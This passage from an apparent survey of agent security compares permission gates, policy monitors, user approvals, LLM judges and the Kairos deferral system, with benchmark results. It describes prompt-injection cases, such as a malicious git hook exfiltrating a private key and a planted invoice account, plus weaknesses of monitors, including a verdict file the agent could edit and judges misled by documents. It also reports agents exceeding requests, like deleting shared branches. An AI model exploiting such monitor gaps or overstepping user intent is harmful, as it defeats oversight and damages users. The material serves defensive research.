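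PerMIT can also share memories between users. Once enough users have approved an entry for a tool, other users' agents can use it without a new decision. Under one set of assumptions about reviewers' accuracy, the chance that a harmful entry gets enough approvals is at most 0.9% per attempt, but the risk rises if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In a trial with communities of up to 90 agents, none of 12 harmful entries got enough approvals. However, the reviewers in each community all used the same family of models, so they may well have tended to make the same mistakes.

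An approval in PerMIT covers a value and a tool, but not the rest of the call. If someone approves an account number so that `pay_invoice` can pay one supplier, the agent can later use the same number to pay another supplier without asking again. The approval also does not establish that the number is correct, because Jiang and colleagues define trust by where a value came from and who authorized it.

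## Why a permitted call can still be the wrong one

A call can be wrong even if nobody is attacking the agent and every value in the call has a known source. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. A gate would have let the command through because it was valid and the user's account could delete the branches.

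### Where the openness lies

The tool call in this example, like any other, was as exact as a system call, but the way the model chose it was open-ended. A programmer decides in advance when an ordinary program makes each system call, and other people can read and test the code before anyone relies on it. A model chooses each tool call during the task, based on a request in everyday language and whatever it has read since.

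Some arguments are open-ended too. `send_email` accepts any text, and whether a message is appropriate depends on what it will mean to the recipient.

The tool may also pass its argument to another language model, as when an agent starts a sub-agent. A shell interprets its argument by a fixed grammar, so an expert can usually work out what a command will do. A sub-agent told to "tidy the supplier files" has to decide what tidying involves, so nobody can predict its actions from the call alone.

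These differences suggest an argument about the limits of gates:

1. A gate secures an action only if the privileged code can decide from the entry point, the arguments and the recorded caller whether to perform it.
2. Operating systems make this decision using rules that someone wrote in advance.
3. Whether an agent's call is right depends on what the user meant.
4. For open-ended tasks, no rule written in advance captures what the user meant.

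It follows that gates can limit what an agent does but cannot ensure that the user asked for it.

The argument describes gates a little too narrowly, because privileged code can also check provenance labels or a record of earlier calls, and some of the strongest defenses do. These labels and records show where a value came from and what has already happened, but not the user's purpose.

The contrast with operating systems is also weaker than it looks, because system calls take open-ended arguments too. The call that writes to a file accepts any bytes, and the call that starts a program accepts any program the user may run. Kernels have never checked intent either. If a user types a command that deletes the wrong folder, the kernel deletes it because the user's account has permission. The kernel enforces permissions, while the people who write and run programs are responsible for what the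 programs are used for.

Operating system gates therefore have the same limit. It matters more for agents because a model now makes many of the decisions about which calls will serve a purpose, and usually nobody reviews those decisions before the calls take effect.

The argument's last premise, that no rule written in advance can capture what the user meant, is the easiest to challenge. Some tasks are less open-ended than others, and people have already written such rules for some of them.

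### Rules for an airline and rules for an office

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a monitor that checks each tool call against rules in Datalog, a logic language from database research. FORGE records every message, call and result in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. A rule can refer to anything in a call's history, as in this example:

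```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

It denies an action if the action sends something to an outsider, untrusted input may have influenced it, and it may carry sensitive data.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Each business has hundreds of lines of written rules on things like cancellations and refunds, which the researchers translated into Datalog. One rule stops the agent from adding bags to a booking unless the customer has asked for them. The agents had the original rules in their prompts whether or not FORGE was in use.

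With FORGE, average task success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. Blocking calls helped because FORGE returns a reason for each refusal, so the model can correct its mistake. The gains came mainly from tasks where FORGE had blocked a call, and for the airline, success on those tasks rose by 31 percentage points. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE.

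A rule written in advance works well here because the business has already decided what its agent may do for a customer. The office, banking and travel tasks in AgentDojo have no such rules. Palumbo and colleagues tried two general policies on them, with a GPT-4o agent that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. One policy, from FIDES, blocked consequential calls once the context contained untrusted text. The other checked individual arguments and whether the user had requested the action's effect.

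| Policy | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Policy from FIDES | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Checks on each action and its arguments | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The more detailed policy preserved far more of the agent's usefulness, but the agent still lost about a quarter of the tasks it could complete without a policy.

FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies will not run, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records events accurately. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy matches what the user wants. A language model can translate everyday instructions into Datalog, but it may omit a condition or invent one, so a developer has to check the translation. FORGE also needs the policy before the agent starts. Other systems, such as Progent, have a model write rules for each new task, but nobody has a way to prove that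 such rules match the user's intent.

### A verified monitor with a missing rule

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, go further in verifying the monitor itself. Agenra is a policy language with an enforcement core written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In the main example, an agent has to send the public part of a confidential report to Alice. The policy sets three conditions:

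- The body of the email must come from `Sanitize`, a tool that keeps only approved fields.
- The address must match the result of one particular directory lookup.
- The agent may try to send the email only once, even if the attempt fails.

The proofs show that the core applies such conditions correctly, whatever calls the agent proposes. They assume that every send passes through the monitor, that calls run one at a time, that `Sanitize` removes what it should, and that the directory contains Alice's real address. The proofs do not cover the Python code that connects the core to the tools, so that code must also work.

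At first, the policy for this one email required the body to be classified "Public" but did not require it to come from `Sanitize`, so the agent could have sent Alice any public text. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls from their trials with real models, the monitor accepted five with a body from the wrong source. They then added the requirement that the body come from `Sanitize`.

Under the new condition, the agent could still run `Sanitize` on a stranger's text, and the output would qualify. A further rule about the tool's input closes this gap. The core enforced its policy correctly throughout, but specialists in writing such policies had missed two requirements for a single email. The proofs could not reveal these omissions because they check the agent's actions against the policy, not against what the user wanted.

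Widening a permission can also unexpectedly block a legitimate task and allow an action that the old policy prevented. Suppose an agent has two permissions, listed in order. The first allows it to delete file B once, and the second allows it to delete file A once. A developer then widens the first to cover either file. The monitor counts each call against the first permission that fits, so if the agent deletes A, it uses up the wider permission and can no longer delete B. It can still use the second permission to delete A again if someone restores the file.

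Agenra can check whether a policy change preserves every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. In a test on 51 changes, it certified all 21 that preserved these sequences and none of the other 30. A certificate does not show that the change is safe. For example, raising the limit on emails to Alice from one to two preserves all the old sequences but also lets the agent send a second email.

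A correct monitor can block the wrong email, but the model may still fail to send the right one. In 20 trial runs with fixed attacks, an unguarded agent based on the model Qwen sent the confidential report 15 times. With Agenra as the monitor, it never sent the report, but it completed the legitimate delivery in only five of the 20 runs, the same number as without a guard.

### What people approve

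If nobody can write the right rule in advance, the harness can ask the user, who knows what the request meant. Agenra supports approvals that cover one exact call, including all its arguments and their origins, and the monitor uses up the approval before the tool runs. This avoids the weakness in PerMIT, where an approved account number can reappear in a payment to another supplier. But the monitor can check only that an approval exists, not whether the user made a good decision.

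People often approve requests without looking closely. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore recruited 1,053 paid testers and, during a coding session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

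The testers worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than developers do with their own code. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts with an automatic check. The true detection rate may well be higher, but the decline during a session is harder to attribute to the artificial setting.

Prompts can also fail to tell people what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, which users call "YOLO mode", and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

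Letting users set rules in advance can reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, and another relied on a model's review. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

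The group with rules blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved every action, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time once Yan included setup time.

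Most participants declined to commit to a rule in advance, which supports the premise that such rules do not capture what people want. The result also shows that people may approve something they did not request, even when asked at the right moment.

People seem to review some kinds of request more carefully than others. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. A plan may be easier to compare with a goal than a command is, although users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists plan approval among the ways to reduce fatigue. But a plan leaves out details the agent hasn't discovered yet. The office assistant's plan to read the invoices and pay them does not include the stranger's account number, because the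 assistant does not have it yet.

Better prompts may help with such details. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether an action can be undone. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, since they may reflect habit or pressure to finish. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set.

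### Models that judge other models' calls

A second language model can compare a call with the user's request without getting tired. AgentBouncer uses one to judge system calls, and several widely used products use one to judge an agent's actions. The designs differ mainly in what text the model receives. More text helps the model assess the action but also gives an attacker more ways to influence its judgment.

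| Judge | What it reads besides the proposed action |
|---|---|
| Codex CLI's reviewer | Tool output and the agent's own justification, among other things |
| Claude Code's classifier | The user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls |
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | The user's goal, but no unfiltered web content |

A judge should also refuse an action if it cannot reach a decision. Li and colleagues tested this in Claude Code and Codex CLI by giving each harness five kinds of faulty reply from the judge, including an empty reply, an error and a dropped connection. Both products blocked the action every time, though only after one to three minutes of retries. In further tests with gpt-6.1-sol as the judge, Codex CLI's reviewer approved all 30 harmless actions and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15.

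Li and colleagues did not try to make a judge approve a harmful action, so these results do not show how well the judges resist deception. The design gives some reason for concern. Both judges are outside the agent, but they read the text of the action, which the agent writes. Codex CLI's reviewer also reads tool output, which may contain an attacker's words. A misled agent might therefore pass on the text that misled it, or offer a plausible reason for its action. Codex CLI also stored the verdict in a file that the agent could change.

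Claude Code's classifier is given less context for this reason. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward approval, and removes tool results because hostile text usually enters through them. Including both lowered the classifier's performance on actions that went beyond what users had authorized. The classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when the user's messages were also removed, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

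The classifier starts with a fast filter that gives a yes or no and errs toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about the case before making a final decision. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the reasoning step reduced this to 0.4%. But the reasoning step also let more harmful actions through, so the full classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had exceeded the user's request, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone.

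In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change did not authorize the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier detected something resembling consent but did not check whether it covered so drastic an action. As expected from the argument about gates, a language model can recognize a dangerous operation fairly reliably, but the remaining errors concern what the user meant.

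Later versions did better on other tests. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research then attacked it with synthetic examples, and after Anthropic made changes in response, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, no injected instruction succeeded against the newest Claude models with the classifier on. But only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the classifier had little to stop.

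Sub-agents are a problem for a judge that relies on the user's messages, because a sub-agent's instructions come from another agent but appear where the user's message would normally be. Everything the sub-agent does then seems to have the user's authorization. Claude Code therefore judges the instructions when the parent agent delegates the task, while its judge can still compare them with the real user's words. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results return to the parent.

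Chrome's critic goes further in excluding untrusted text. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), it receives only metadata about each action the browser's agent proposes, and vetoes actions that do not serve the user's goal. It never receives unfiltered web content, so text from a malicious page cannot reach it directly, but the page can still influence the action that the metadata describes. Parker does not specify exactly what the metadata contains or give a success rate, so the strength of this separation is hard to judge.

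A judge with so little context can catch an action that has nothing to do with the task, such as forwarding the inbox during a search for shoes. It would have more trouble with the stranger's invoice, because the user asked the assistant to pay invoices and the proposed action is a payment to a known supplier. Without the email or the supplier records, neither Chrome's critic nor Claude Code's classifier could tell that the account number belonged to someone else. Anthropic accepts a similar limit when an agent tries to cancel a job by its number, since the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the number or made it up.

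Chrome uses other safeguards alongside its critic for such cases. According to Parker, the agent tries to stop before a purchase or payment and ask the user to approve or complete it. Chrome also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task, which limits the damage if the critic approves the wrong action.

### When each step is acceptable

Calls that a policy allows individually can still cause harm together. Suppose the office assistant may pay up to 2,000 at a time. It could then make ten payments of 1,900 and move 19,000 without breaking the rule. The rule also needs to limit the running total, much as Agenra limits how often an agent may act.

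Other sequences combine different tools. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, an agent reads a document from a vendor, reads a confidential internal file and sends an email to an outsider. Each step could be part of ordinary work, but the combination is dangerous because the vendor's document may contain an instruction to send out the confidential data. FORGE's Datalog rule blocks the email because the graph connects it to both files. In a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, an agent with only a written warning against leaking data sent the secret in all five attacks, while FORGE with this rule stopped all five.

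FORGE can do this because the evidence is already in its graph when the agent tries to send the email. Sometimes the evidence appears only later, as can happen with Agenra's permissions. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, one to delete either A or B and the other to delete either A or C. It asks to delete A. If the monitor uses up the first permission, the agent can't later delete B, and if it uses up the second, the agent can't later delete C. The right choice depends on a request that the agent has not yet made. Shivakumar and colleagues used Lean to check a proof that no fixed method of choosing can avoid this problem if it sees only the calls so far and cannot revise its choice. Barth and Mitchell had proved the general result for digital licenses in 2006.

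Attacks can have the same structure. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up a code repository using an online guide. The guide's instructions include installing a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a change to the repository. Many projects use hooks, so refusing them all would block legitimate work. But this hook tries to send the user's private key to an attacker. A monitor that must immediately allow or deny the installation has to guess, because the harmful behavior begins only when the hook runs.

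### Holding an action until more is known

Kairos can delay the decision. It runs the agent in a virtual machine and controls the machine's access to the user's working files and the network. It sees the same file operations and network requests whether they come from a built-in tool, a shell command or a script that the agent has written. For each one, it follows a policy that specifies which sources to trust and who may receive which data:

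- If an explicit rule forbids the operation, Kairos refuses it.
- If the values that direct the operation come from trusted sources, and the recipient may have the data, Kairos allows it.
- In all other cases, Kairos defers the decision to a judge, which can be a language model or a person.

While a decision is pending, Kairos tries to let the agent continue. It writes file changes to a temporary copy that only the agent can see. It holds a request that would change something on another computer and gives the agent a stand-in reply. But if the agent needs a real answer, as when it fetches a web page, the judge has to decide before the request goes out.

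Kairos holds only the operations that the policy cannot approve and later ones that may depend on them. The judge must decide as soon as a held operation, or anything based on a stand-in reply, would otherwise take effect outside the virtual machine, which can happen before the task ends. In the current version, a second operation that needs holding also forces a decision on the first.

In the repository example, Kairos proceeds as follows:

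1. The agent writes the hook, and Kairos puts it in the temporary copy because the instruction came from an untrusted guide.
2. The agent saves a change, which runs the hook.
3. The hook tries to send the private key to the attacker, and the policy refuses the request.
4. The judge sees this attempt and discards the hook.

The hook never reaches the real repository. Kairos tells the agent which operation it refused and that the rest of the task is still valid. Kairos cannot remove the guide's text from the agent's context, so the agent may try something similar.

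Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo and two related benchmarks, AgentDyn and AutoDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks whose steps can't be listed in advance. AutoDojo has an attacker that rewrites its injected text to get past the defense.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, no defense | Attacks that succeeded, Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed, no defense | Ordinary tasks completed, Kairos |
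|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

Few other defenses have reduced attacks this much while disrupting ordinary work so little. In the same AgentDojo test, CaMeL allowed 0.2% of attacks but completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks. Kairos was weakest on open-ended work during an attack. On AgentDyn, it reduced the share of attacked runs in which the agent completed the user's task from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps often depended on something Kairos was holding.

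Kairos used about 18% more tokens on ordinary AgentDojo tasks and 34% more during attacks, and the judge accounted for all of the increase. Controlling the virtual machine added about two milliseconds to each file operation and about one to each network request. The overhead was modest because the policy approved 83% of operations in ordinary tasks without consulting the judge.

The judge and the delay accounted for much of the system's usefulness. When Hempel and colleagues turned both off and refused everything the policy could not approve, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, and about as many attacks succeeded as before. The experiment did not separate the benefit of the delay from that of the judge.

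The benchmarks are also a poor test of waiting. Hempel and colleagues note that none of them contains an attack whose steps are each legitimate, the case Kairos was designed for. The benchmark tools were simulated, so the researchers replaced the virtual machine with an adapter that passed on each tool call by name. A real deployment would give Kairos only file operations and network requests, which reveal less about their purpose.

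The judge can still be manipulated because it has to read the untrusted text behind a held operation. In the attacks that succeeded on AutoDojo, the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's own. Hempel and colleagues limit the damage by not letting the judge override an explicit refusal in the policy, but someone has to write that refusal in advance.

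Waiting helps only if the evidence arrives before the action has to take effect. Kairos would hold the assistant's payment to the stranger because the account number came from an email. The judge could read the email and the user's request to pay invoices. But the judge would have to decide before the end of the task, and the real supplier might not complain about the missing payment until weeks later.
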